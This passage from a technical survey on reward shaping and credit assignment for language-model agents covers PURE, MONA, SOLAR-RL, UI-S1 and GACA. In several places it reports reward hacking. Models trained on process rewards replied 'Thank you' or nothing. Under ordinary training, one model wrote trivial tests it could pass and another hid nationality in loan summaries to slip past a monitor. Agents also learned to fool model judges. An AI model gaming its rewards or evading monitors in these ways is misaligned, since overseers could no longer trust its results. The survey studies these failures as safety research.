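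Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to its goal. The same problem can arise when agents learn from human feedback. People tend to give more praise than criticism, so an agent can collect more reward than punishment by repeating a loop. Agents trained this way have needed heavy discounting of future rewards to finish tasks that end at a goal.

### Adding up step scores in mathematical reasoning

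A language model that reasons in text can always write another step, so rewarding individual steps is risky. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this risk to the usual practice of adding up the scores from a process reward model. When people use such a model to choose between finished answers, they typically rate each answer by its lowest step score. In reinforcement learning, the trainer instead rewards each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones.

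One of their training examples is a wrong solution with nine steps. The first three only plan the work, and the other six do the calculation. When credit is computed as a sum, before subtracting any baseline, the three planning steps get +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while the first incorrect step gets −1.07. Training on this answer would encourage the model to plan and discourage it from calculating, so it could learn to write plans without solving anything.

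Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. If w is the step with the lowest score, the return from step t is

G = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

To get this from ordinary training code, PURE changes only the rewards. It multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the worst step:

r\*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight falls on the worst step, and the new rewards sum to the minimum original reward. In the example, this transformation with T = 1 makes every step's credit negative, from −0.14 for the first planning step to −0.32 for the first incorrect step.

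With the minimum, the agent can't gain reward by repeating steps in a loop. If each pickup of the key scores 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 after one pickup or after three. But an extra step can lower the minimum and never raise it, so the agent gains nothing by continuing. The minimum also gives no credit for fixing a mistake. If the agent leaves the key, goes back for it and opens the door, going back gets zero because leaving the key is still the worst step. Correct steps before the mistake share the blame for it, which Cheng and colleagues justify by arguing that those steps led the model to make the mistake.

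Three Qwen models were trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a process reward model trained on human labels. When the step rewards were summed, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average score on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. When the minimum step reward was used instead of the sum, the same model reached 49.3%, about as good as the 48.3% from training on final answers alone.

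These scores come from the best saved version of each model, so they leave out what happened later. At about step 270, accuracy fell sharply while the process rewards kept rising, and something similar happened in every experiment that used only the process reward model. The model being trained had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so the score doesn't reflect whether a solution follows. Using the minimum doesn't prevent this, because a reply with a single harmless step has no bad step to lower its score.

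The choice of baseline produced another exploit. The trainer subtracted the average step score at every step, so answers with more steps had more subtracted in total, and the model learned to put its whole answer into one very long step.

With the minimum, checking final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable, and the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 53.3%. This is 5 points higher than with training on final answers alone, but 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark, AMC23. The evidence that a few checked answers stabilize training is therefore stronger than the evidence that the combination improves the model's mathematics.

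Even the combination failed when the process rewards were doubled while training a general 7-billion-parameter model. At step 361, long and highly repetitive answers began to pass the final-answer check, and within five updates training collapsed. Treating these answers as wrong helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

### Rewards written by language models

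Designers now also ask language models to write rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions in Python and trained agents on them with PPO. The functions did not have to be differences of potentials. In one task, DoorKey, which closely resembles the running example, the agent must find a key in a small grid, unlock a door and reach a goal.

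One reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every move forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, moving forward at every step forever would give a total discounted reward of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, twice as much as a final reward of 1. Wang and colleagues call this fault *reward flooding*. The other common fault was misunderstanding the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. Occasionally the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

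Whether an agent learned the harder version of DoorKey depended almost entirely on which generated reward function it was trained with. Across ten functions, the average success rate was 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Across ten agents trained with the same function, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. In a task where the agent had to avoid lava, adding generated rewards lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%.

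To repair a function, the method trains an agent on it for 500 episodes and applies simple rules to the results. It flags possible reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeed. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it flags that the shaping may be too weak. The language model then revises the function, up to three times. The table compares this method with a single attempt at writing the function and with versions that give the language model less information.

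| What the language model gets for its revision | DoorKey, success | KeyCorridor, success |
|---|---|---|
| no revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| average reward and success rate | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| the same, plus a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| the same, plus the diagnosis for this function | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list of common mistakes seems to account for much of the improvement, since the further gain from the diagnosis is within the noise on both tasks. Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the list and a full description of the environment before their first attempts. After correction for multiple comparisons, there was no statistically significant difference between first attempts and revisions for any model on either task. The diagnoses may therefore be most useful for finding out which warnings belong in the original instructions.

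The rules also raise false alarms, since an agent may make useful progress and earn bonuses before it has had many successes. In a small test with three runs per condition, turning off the warning about reward hacking raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Running tasks have no success condition, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and the warning appeared after every trial. In response, the language model removed parts of the reward that worked. A one-legged robot trained this way scored 525, compared with 882 for ordinary training with the same number of episodes.

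The rule can detect flooding because it compares the shaped reward with a separate measure of success. If that measure is missing or wrong, the comparison is misleading.

### What the usual safeguards leave exposed

The table shows how four forms of the key bonus change the undiscounted average reward for three policies in the version of the task with an access card.

| Bonus for picking up the key | Pick up the key three times, never try the door | Pick up the key once, try the door | Take the card, try the door |
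|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 every time | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 every time, repaid when the agent drops the key or the run ends | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 for the first pickup only | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 every time, but at most 0.04 per run | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Taking the bonus back later gives it the *potential form*, which keeps the best policy the same. But the bonus may then no longer help. It cancels out when GRPO compares whole rollouts, and *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) makes a similar point about PPO, whose advantage estimates usually combine rewards over many steps. The paper therefore applies its shaping to soft actor-critic, which learns a Q function from the shaped reward at each step. The potential form also keeps the best policy for the task's own reward even when that reward is wrong.

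A *one-time milestone* stops the agent from collecting the same bonus again, and it is easy to program if the reward function has access to the history of the current run. But the agent still prefers the key to the card. Wang and colleagues note that a one-time bonus can change which trajectories are preferable. A long list of milestones also lets the agent collect many rewards without finishing.

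*Clipping* works better when it limits the total bonus in a run than when it limits each bonus separately. If the trainer caps the bonus for each pickup at 0.1, the loop takes more pickups to become the better choice, but eleven pickups still earn 1.1, while one pickup and a try at the door earn 1.0 on average. If the bonuses in a run are never negative and never add up to more than c, they can raise a worse policy's average reward by at most c, so the policy that scores best with the bonus has a success rate at most c below the best possible. With c set to 0.04, the agent would correctly choose the card.

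This guarantee covers only the best policy, and training may still go wrong before reaching it. If all four rollouts in a group fail but three earn the full capped bonus, GRPO's normalization gives the group the same scores as three successes and one failure, however small the cap. Until some rollouts succeed, GRPO will therefore reinforce a useless milestone as strongly as a real success.

*Annealing* reduces the bonus to zero during training. Bahrpeyma notes that guidance may become less useful as the policy improves, which is a reason to phase it out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a version by Behboudian and colleagues (2022), which multiplies the expected return from shaping by a coefficient that falls linearly from 1 to 0. The last part of training uses only the task's own reward, so the optimal policy in that part is also optimal for the task.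 However, an agent that has learned to exploit the bonus needs enough remaining training time to unlearn the exploit.

Reducing the bonus steadily can leave little time for this. If the key bonus starts at 0.5 and γ is 0.99, picking up and dropping the key remains better than going to the door until the bonus falls below 0.018, when 96% of the decline is over. By then the agent may hardly ever enter the corridor. Once the bonus is zero, a group of rollouts that all stay in the room has identical rewards, and GRPO learns nothing from it. Removing the bonus earlier or keeping some random exploration would help.

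### When the outcome reward is wrong

All these safeguards assume that the task's own reward is right. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a racing-game agent that went in circles instead of finishing the race. The agent was following the game's reward function, so a potential-based bonus would have left the circling optimal.

Better credit assignment can make this kind of problem worse. Suppose the reward depends on a sensor that detects whether the door is open. In the first room, the agent can take the key, leave it, or jam the sensor so that it always reports an open door. If the agent chooses each option a third of the time, its expected reward is (0.9 + 0.1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Taking the key has an advantage of +0.23, and jamming the sensor has one of +0.33. Training with a perfect critic would therefore lead the agent to jam the sensor, however many steps separated the jamming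 from the reward.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this *multi-step reward hacking*. They define it as an agent following an undesired strategy that earns a high return, where at least two steps are each necessary for that return but insufficient alone. A single bad action that earns a high reward is single-step hacking. They expect overseers to have more trouble detecting multi-step hacking, partly because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones.

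MONA, developed at Google DeepMind, stops passing later rewards back to earlier actions. Each action is trained to maximize only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is any immediate reward from the environment and r_A is an overseer's approval. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task and must not base the approval on what actually happens afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

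In the sensor example, an overseer who knows that keys open doors would approve of taking the key and see no reason to jam the sensor. Training would not credit the first action with the high reward at the end. The same change would also prevent the pickup loop. Dropping the key leads to more reward only because the agent can pick it up again later, so an agent trained one step at a time would go to the door as long as the overseer preferred that to dropping the key.

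### What happened in MONA's three environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected the first.

In the programming environment, the model first writes tests for a problem and then writes code to pass them. A judge scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set where every answer is the same, and then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. This model scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests but lower on a separate set of thorough ones. The result held across ten runs of each method. The set-up was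 partly artificial because the model could already program well and the researchers had to prompt it to start out as a "bad programmer".

In the loan environment, the model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicates the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always does. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. Given identical finances, it described an English applicant's income less favourably than a Welsh applicant's. Changing only the nationality in the applications greatly reduced this model's accuracy but had no effect on the MONA model's. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

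The monitor apparently had little to do with this result. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reward for the final decision can teach a model to encode information, but weaker evidence that a monitor's penalties cause this.

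The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode is meant to end when the camera detects the first box falling in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many future steps the agent took into account. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With a long enough horizon, it blocked the camera.

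### The cost of relying on approval

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward than one trained to maximize it over the whole run. In the programming and loan environments, the extra reward came from exploits, which MONA is meant to prevent. In other tasks, it could come from good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The move later proved brilliant, but it looked like a blunder to top players, so an overseer would be unlikely to have approved it in advance.

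How well this works also depends on the quality of the approval. In the grid environment, an agent trained with noisier approval had to look further ahead to complete the task, which made the exploit more likely. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent completed the task without blocking the camera, but a trainer would have to find that horizon without knowing what the exploit looked like.

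Trying to improve the approval by checking it against results can bring the hacking back. In another loan experiment, the researchers based the approval of each summary on the decision that a frozen model made after reading it. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality in its decisions. This kind of check is close to the fresh continuations that Kazemnejad and colleagues use to estimate values, and to the reruns that Jung and colleagues use to check a judge's claims. Reruns can correct a mistaken judge if the outcome reward is right, but if that reward is wrong, they confirm that the exploit works and give it credit.

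A trainer therefore has to decide whether to trust the outcome or the overseer more. The outcome is more trustworthy when tests fully specify what a program should do. If the agent can influence how it is evaluated, as in the programming environment, the trainer has more reason to rely on the overseer's approval. The evidence on language models comes from tasks with only two steps, whereas an agent with fifty steps would need an overseer able to judge each step in advance. Rahman and colleagues found that current judges often fail to find the first mistake even in hindsight.

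MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacking either. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommended making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they considered better monitoring sufficient. They proposed it for later systems whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate, and for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable.

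## Shaping step rewards from the whole trajectory

A trainer can judge an agent's steps by comparing each action with what a human expert did on the same screen in a recording, as well as by the final outcome or an overseer's approval. This is attractive for agents that operate phones and computers through screenshots, because live apps are slow and costly to train on, while public datasets contain thousands of recorded tasks. But scoring each step separately ignores how the rest of the attempt went. *Trajectory-aware shaping* sets step rewards afterward, based on the quality of the whole trajectory. Two methods, SOLAR-RL and UI-S1, do this without running any apps during training.

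### SOLAR-RL: credit up to the first failure

*SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 15,000 recorded tasks. For every recorded screen, the agent's model proposes eight actions. The method links the first proposal for each screen into one chain, the second into another, and so on, then cuts each chain off at the first action that differs from the expert's.

Every action gets a raw score between 0 and 1. For a click, the score is

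exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance from the expert's click and σ sets the tolerance. Typed text scores by its overlap with the expert's text, and a system button such as Back scores 1 if the expert pressed the same button and 0 otherwise. An action counts as valid if it is close enough to the expert's. A valid action keeps its raw score, and an invalid one gets −(1 − raw score).

The method then sets a target for the total reward of a chain with T steps:

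R = (sum of raw scores) / T + T / N + success

Here N is the length of the expert's recording, and success is 1 if the chain completes the task and 0 if not. To reach this total, the method first gives each step a base reward:

valid step: sₜ / (sum of valid scores)

invalid step: −[ |sₜ| / (sum of invalid scores, without their signs) + λ × (number of invalid steps) / (average chain length in the batch) ]

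where sₜ is the signed score and λ sets the strength of the extra penalty. Finally, it calculates the gap between the target and the sum of the base rewards, and divides the gap equally among the valid steps.

Suppose the expert needed ten steps, a chain has four valid steps followed by a failure, and the extra penalty is 0.1. The target is 3.9/5 + 5/10 + 0 = 0.78 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.28. The base rewards add up to −0.1, so the gap is 1.38. Each of the four valid steps gets an equal share of it, an extra 0.345.

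| Step | Raw score | Signed score | Base reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.24 | +0.59 |
| 2 | 1.0 | +1.0 | +0.27 | +0.62 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.22 | +0.56 |
| 4 | 1.0 | +1.0 | +0.27 | +0.62 |
| 5 (fails) | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Total | 3.9 | 2.9 | −0.1 | 1.28 |

The failing step would get −1.1 whether it was a near miss or completely wrong, because the formula divides its score by the sum of all invalid scores, and a chain that ends at its first failure has only one invalid score. The penalty also doesn't lower the chain's total reward, since the method offsets it by giving the valid steps more reward.

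Dividing the gap equally has an odd effect on short chains. The next table shows this, assuming that every valid step scores 1, the failing step scores 0.2, and the recording again has ten steps.

| First failure | Target | Reward for each valid step | Return from step 1, with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 2 | 0.80 | 1.90 | 0.86 |
| step 5 | 1.34 | 0.61 | 1.37 |
| step 10 | 1.92 | 0.34 | 1.79 |
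| none | 3.00 | 0.30 | 2.41 |

The same correct first action earns 1.90 if the chain fails at the next step and 0.30 if the chain completes the task. Comparing these immediate rewards would favour the first action of the worst chain, but discounted returns rank the chains correctly. Zhou and colleagues list a discount of 0.95 but don't explain how they turn the step rewards into advantages. They also assign the target to every step as a trajectory-level reward. Adding this to the step reward would give the first action its highest reward in the successful chain (3.30), but the action would still earn more in a chain that fails at step 2 (2.70) than in one that fails at step 5 (1.95).

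### UI-S1: the agent's own history, with patches

*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also uses recorded screens, but the history it gives the model at each step contains the model's own earlier actions and reasoning. Ordinary training on recordings shows the model the expert's earlier actions instead, although a working agent has to continue from its own.

The method shows the model the next recorded screen as long as the model's action matches the expert's. After a mismatch, that screen would no longer follow from the model's action, so the method *patches* the history by replacing that action with the expert's and continues the rollout. The final version allows one patch per rollout and ends the rollout at the next mismatch. Its patches contain no reasoning, though Lu and colleagues also tried prompting the agent's model or a separate one to write some while concealing that it had received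 a hint.

Each step earns 0.1 for a correctly formatted response, another 0.4 for the right type of action, and another 0.5 for matching the expert exactly. The return from a step is the sum of these rewards up to and including the first mismatch, discounted by γ = 0.5 per step. Suppose two rollouts follow a four-step recording. One matches the expert at every step. The other chooses the right type of action but the wrong target at step 3, gets a patch, and matches at step 4.

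| Step | Return if every step matches | Return with a mismatch at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.875 | 1.625 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The correct action at step 4 doesn't raise the returns of earlier steps, since the model reached that screen only because of the patch.

UI-S1 standardizes the returns of all the rollouts at the same step to get a step-level advantage Aˢ, and standardizes a return for the whole rollout to get a trajectory-level advantage Aᴱ. It then adds them:

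A = Aᴱ + ωAˢ

with ω = 1. If the standard deviation of these advantages is too small, the trainer keeps sampling new rollouts until it exceeds 0.3. This is GiGPO's combination of two comparisons, but UI-S1 doesn't have to wait for states to repeat, because every rollout that gets as far as step t sees the same recorded screen there.

In the example, the flawless rollout gets a step-level advantage of +1 at each of the first three steps, the patched rollout gets −1, and both get 0 at step 4. The trajectory-level part is less clear. Lu and colleagues describe it as using the total return, but their formula uses the return from the last step, which contains only that step's reward. Under that formula, both rollouts get 0. If we use the return from step 1, they get +1 and −1, and the patched rollout is penalized even for its correct last step.

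The mismatch at step 3 also lowers the credit for steps 1 and 2, where both rollouts chose the right action. This can be reasonable in UI-S1, because the model's earlier reasoning stays in its history and may have led to the mistake. It is harder to justify in SOLAR-RL, which describes the proposals at each step as independent. If the model sees only the expert's history, proposal 3 at one screen has no influence on proposal 3 at the next, and the two are in the same chain only because they share a number. A later failure then only adds noise to the credit for earlier steps.

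### Whether the shaping is potential-based

SOLAR-RL's target adds a quality term and a progress term to the task's own reward, the success term. If these two additions came from a potential, they would not change the best policy under the conditions given earlier. Two trajectories of equal length with the same first and last states would also get the same total addition, by the formula for shaped returns in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022).

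SOLAR-RL fails this test. Two successful ten-step chains over the same screens get totals of 3.0 and 2.8 if one has a raw score of 1.0 at every step and the other has 0.8 because its clicks were slightly off-centre. The reward for a step in SOLAR-RL also depends on what happens after it, which no potential based on the past could include. That rules out even potentials that use the agent's history as well as its current state, such as those *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) develops for history-dependent bonuses.

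The added rewards can reverse the ranking of two policies. With the scores from the ten-step table, a policy that completes half its tasks and fails at step 2 in the others averages (3.00 + 0.80)/2 = 1.90. A policy that always fails at step 10 completes no tasks but averages 1.92. A policy that matched every recording perfectly would still score highest, so the conflict matters only while the agent is imperfect. UI-S1 isn't potential-based either, because it adds a reward for each match and never subtracts it later.

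### Whether longer attempts earn more

The term T/N gives longer chains more reward, and it counts the failing step. This does little harm in recorded data because a chain can't be longer than the recording it follows, so the agent can't add steps to collect more reward, and T/N measures how far it got.

In a live app, an agent could take 20 steps that all pass the validity check, on a task that took the expert ten, and never finish. Its target would be 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, the same as for a perfect success in ten steps, and one more harmless step would put it ahead. Zhou and colleagues intend the extra penalty for errors to discourage reward farming in long sequences, but it wouldn't prevent this, because an agent that takes only harmless steps makes no errors. The penalty also gets smaller as chains get longer, because it is divided by the average chain length. *MobileRL* (Xu et al., 2026), which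 trains phone agents through live interaction, instead adjusts the reward for length, using the shortest path as the standard. Capping T/N at 1 would also remove the incentive to go beyond the expert's length.

### When another route would also work

Both methods treat a departure from the recording as a mistake. In the key-and-door task, suppose the expert took the key, walked down the left corridor and opened the door. The true advantage of either corridor is 0, but under SOLAR-RL an agent that takes the key and turns right gets −1.1 for the corridor, with the same extra penalty as before, while one that turns left gets +1.

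Matching does protect against luck at the door. An agent that leaves the key behind gets −1.1 at once, and a lucky opening can't turn this into a success. The method therefore replaces noise from the outcome with a bias toward whatever the expert did. That bias is harmless if the agent can always follow the expert's route, but it could matter in an app where only the other route is available.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, call such a reward *partially verifiable*: a match shows that an action is valid, but a mismatch doesn't show that it is invalid. They derive a lower bound on the chance of completing a task with H steps:

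success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

M is the average probability of the expert's action, η is the average probability of other valid actions, and C measures how far the agent's states differ from the recorded ones. The bound assumes that every failure includes at least one invalid action, and that the agent visits only states found in the recordings. With H = 10, C = 1 and a matching score of 90% (M = 0.9), the bound is 0 if the expert's action is always the only valid one, but 0.8 if the agent chooses another valid action 8% of the time.

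Their remedy is to reduce the penalty for a mismatch when few of the sampled actions match the expert's:

weight of a negative advantage = min(λ₀ + κp, 1)

where p is the fraction of matches and λ₀ and κ are constants, with κ usually positive. If nearly all the samples match, a mismatch is probably a real mistake and gets close to the full penalty. This makes errors in the labels less harmful on average, but it doesn't identify them. If the agent turns right half the time, p is 0.5, and if it leaves the key half the time, p is also 0.5. Both actions would get the same weight, though only leaving the key is a mistake.

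*AndroidControl-Curated* (Leung, Xi and Zuo, 2025) found such cases in AndroidControl, a dataset of phone tasks that both SOLAR-RL and UI-S1 use for training. In one task, the agent has to search for a venison goulash recipe. The recorded action is to type the text, but clicking on the search bar first is also valid. The paper reports that 8.12% of samples have several valid actions and 37.63% have wrong labels. It is unclear whether these percentages refer to all samples or only to the suspicious ones that three strong models had failed, since the paper elsewhere estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is flawed. In one wrongly labeled sample, the screen already shows the search results the agent needs, but the labeled action is to swipe left. Matching that label is a mistake, which contradicts the part of the definition in *GUI-Libra* that treats a match as reliably correct.

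Distance is also a poor guide to what a click does. *ENVS* (2026) points out that differently written actions can have the same effect on a screen, while similar ones can lead to different states. SOLAR-RL scores a click at the far end of a wide button lower than one in the middle, even though both have the same effect. A click a few pixels outside a small button may score well but open something else. Leung and colleagues instead accept any click inside the right element.

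### Whether the first departure is the mistake that matters

Even a real mistake may not have caused the failure. Suppose an agent leaves the key behind and walks to the door. It could still go back, but it uses up its remaining steps trying the handle. The agent first departs from the expert when it leaves the key. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) would also count this step as the decisive error, assuming everything after the correction goes right. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) looks for the *first fatal step*, after which no sequence of actions could complete the task within the remaining steps. Here, that is the later attempt at the handle that leaves too little time to fetch the key. Every failed run from a solvable start has exactly one such step, but its position depends on the step limit.

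These definitions call for different training signals. Penalizing the first departure teaches the agent to avoid getting into trouble, while penalizing the fatal step teaches it to get out in time. Rahman and colleagues label each step separately, which allows for runs that succeed despite a mistake. They also found failures with no single decisive mistake, for which a rule based on one breakdown would be misleading.

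SOLAR-RL can miss whether an agent recovers from a mistake, as an example from Zhou and colleagues shows. An agent has to resend the latest message to a contact. In two attempts, it starts by holding its finger on an entry in the list of conversations, which doesn't help. It then opens the right conversation and tries holding its finger on the message itself. In one attempt, it then types the message again and succeeds, while in the other it never changes its approach. Zhou and colleagues conclude that long tasks require repeated recovery. But if the expert opened the conversation directly, SOLAR-RL would cut both attempts off at the first touch and reward them identically.

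UI-S1 also does not teach the model to recover from its mistakes. When the method detects a wrong action, the patch overwrites it, so detected mistakes never appear in the model's history and the next screen is always one that the expert reached. The model learns to continue from its own correct steps and from corrected ones. To practise recovery, it would need screens that show the results of its mistakes.

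### Replacing the expert with a learned verifier

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a trained verifier or critic could judge validity where expert labels are missing, but warn that this could lead to noisy rewards, drifting calibration and reward hacking.

A good verifier could accept both corridors, but with recorded data this would help for only one step. If the agent turns right and the verifier accepts the turn, the next recorded screen still shows the left corridor. Following the new route requires a live app, a simulator or another recording. Using a verifier to correct the bias towards the expert's route therefore takes more resources than training on the original recording alone.

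Stopping at the first failure also makes small error rates matter more. If a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of valid steps, and its errors are independent, it will cut off 65% of flawless ten-step attempts. If it rejects 18%, it will cut off 86%. Current judges of single screen actions have error rates in this range or worse. On a test set of 428 steps, the best judge in *Bel* (2026) was right 81.8% of the time, and several proprietary models were right 62.9% to 68.5% of the time. On another set, the best judge reached 73.5%, while a rule that looked only at the type of action reached 63.6%. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reports better agreement with human annotators on 200 steps, about 89% for a critic that judges an action in advance and 91% for one that also sees the next screen.

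Later steps may help a judge recognize other routes to the goal. The critic in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) rates how well the agent carried out each action and how much the action contributed to the current subgoal. It uses later steps only to check whether the action had a useful effect. Such a critic could approve a click on the search bar after seeing the agent type the recipe's name. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) combines a judgment of the whole attempt with a check of each action before the agent carries it out. This check can stop a bad action, but it can't take the action's results into account.

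Wrongly accepting a bad step is worse, because the step earns a positive reward instead of −1.1, the chain continues, and the agent can learn to exploit the error. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent trained against a model judge learned to write outputs that made the judge approve them by mistake. The researchers stopped this by adding another check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the effect on tasks where the true reward can be calculated exactly. In every replication, training with a verifier that accepted too much led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward.

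A more accurate verifier reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak verifier with one that agreed with a panel of reference judges 92% of the time. Even with the stronger verifier, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the agent newly earned credit for during training. Those experiments used written answers to medical and science questions. A screen agent in a live app might exploit T/N more easily, since waiting or scrolling up and down may look valid at every step.

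## Whether finer credit improves training

Nearly every method described so far, including GiGPO, HCAPO, ECPO and Wang and colleagues' AdaStep, scored higher than GRPO in its own paper. These gains may have come from crediting the steps that mattered, but they may also have come from more feedback of any kind, more computation or better tuning. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one factor and hold the others fixed.

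### Giving the same weights to the wrong steps

One way to test placement is to shuffle the weights among the steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its method, GACA, starts from two scores for each step: GRPO's comparison between whole trajectories, Aᴱ, and GiGPO's comparison at the same state, Aˢ. It mixes them:

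A = (1 − λ)Aᴱ + λAˢ

GiGPO combines the two scores in the same way at every step. GACA gives more weight to Aˢ where the agent's response was surprising. It takes the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the response, divides it by the mean over the trajectory to get a score c, and sets

λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

| Credit | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Trajectory-level only (λ = 0) | 85.94% |
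| Step-level only (λ = 1) | 84.60% |
| Fixed mixture, λ = 0.25 | 91.20% |
| Fixed mixture, λ = 0.5 | 93.05% |
| Fixed mixture, λ = 0.75 | 92.41% |
| Adaptive mixture | 96.88% |
| Adaptive mixture, with c shuffled within each trajectory | 88.54% |

Step-level credit alone did no better than trajectory-level credit alone. GACA scored 11 points higher than trajectory-level credit. About 7 of those points came from combining the two kinds of credit in fixed proportions, and the other 4 came from adapting the proportions.

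The shuffle changes which step gets which λ but keeps the same set of λ values in each trajectory, so the average amount of step-level credit and the computation stay the same. The drop of 8.34 points therefore suggests that it matters at which steps the trainer relies on Aˢ. The shuffled version also did worse than every fixed mixture. Because Aᴱ and Aˢ stay with their own steps, the test doesn't show that Aˢ itself identifies the right actions.

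These figures appear to come from one training run per variant, with each run's best checkpoint evaluated three times on 128 tasks. In other experiments on ALFWorld, repeated training runs had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The effect of the shuffle is twice that, but GACA's lead over the best fixed mixture, about five tasks, is less than one standard deviation.

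It is also unclear why the placement works. In the key-and-door task, the key and corridor decisions are both 50/50 choices, while trying the door is forced. If each action is one token, c is 1.5 for both decisions and 0 for the door, so λ is 0.875 for both decisions and 0.5 for the door. Surprise therefore distinguishes choices from forced moves, but it can't distinguish the key decision, which matters, from the corridor decision, which doesn't.

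A check on the trained agent supports the same conclusion. The researchers took two steps from each of 32 trajectories and sampled new responses at both. Two sampled actions disagreed 17.9% of the time at the step with the higher c, against 10.4% at the other step. The researchers then restored the states and ran the actions to completion to measure how much the choice of action affected the return. The estimated effect was, if anything, smaller at the high-c steps (0.17 against 0.25), with a confidence interval that easily included zero. The test was weak because all the sampled actions were the same at 47 of the 64 states.

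In other settings, giving credit to the correct steps also beat shuffling it, though by smaller or less certain margins. *GraphOPD* (2026) uses distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's judgments of its own attempts, and weights the steps partly by their position in a graph. Dropping the graph signal lowered scores by 3.9 to 10.5 points. Keeping the weights but assigning them to random steps lowered scores by up to 1.6 points more than that for the 7-billion-parameter model, and for the 3-billion-parameter model on two of three benchmarks. With the smallest model, the shuffled weights kept part of the benefit, so some of the gain there came from weighting steps unevenly, regardless of which steps got more weight.

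*Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a mathematics question without changing its answer, then reduces the credit for answer tokens whose probabilities prove unstable. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method did better on five sets of competition problems than a version that shuffled the credit among tokens.

In *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026), steps of failed attempts earn credit by matching a reference. Letting all steps compete equally for that credit, rather than starting with the earliest, raised success on ALFWorld by 3.3 points over three training runs. The change also increased the number of credited steps and the average extra reward, so the gain may not come only from where credit was placed.

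A method can also concentrate credit on the wrong steps. In groups with identical outcomes, credit in FAULT, by Zhu and colleagues, averaged 0.29 on a scale from 0 (all on one step) to 1 (spread evenly over the steps), compared with 0.72 for GiGPO. But FAULT's largest penalty usually fell on a different step from the one a judge considered decisive.

### Denser rewards for a finished plan

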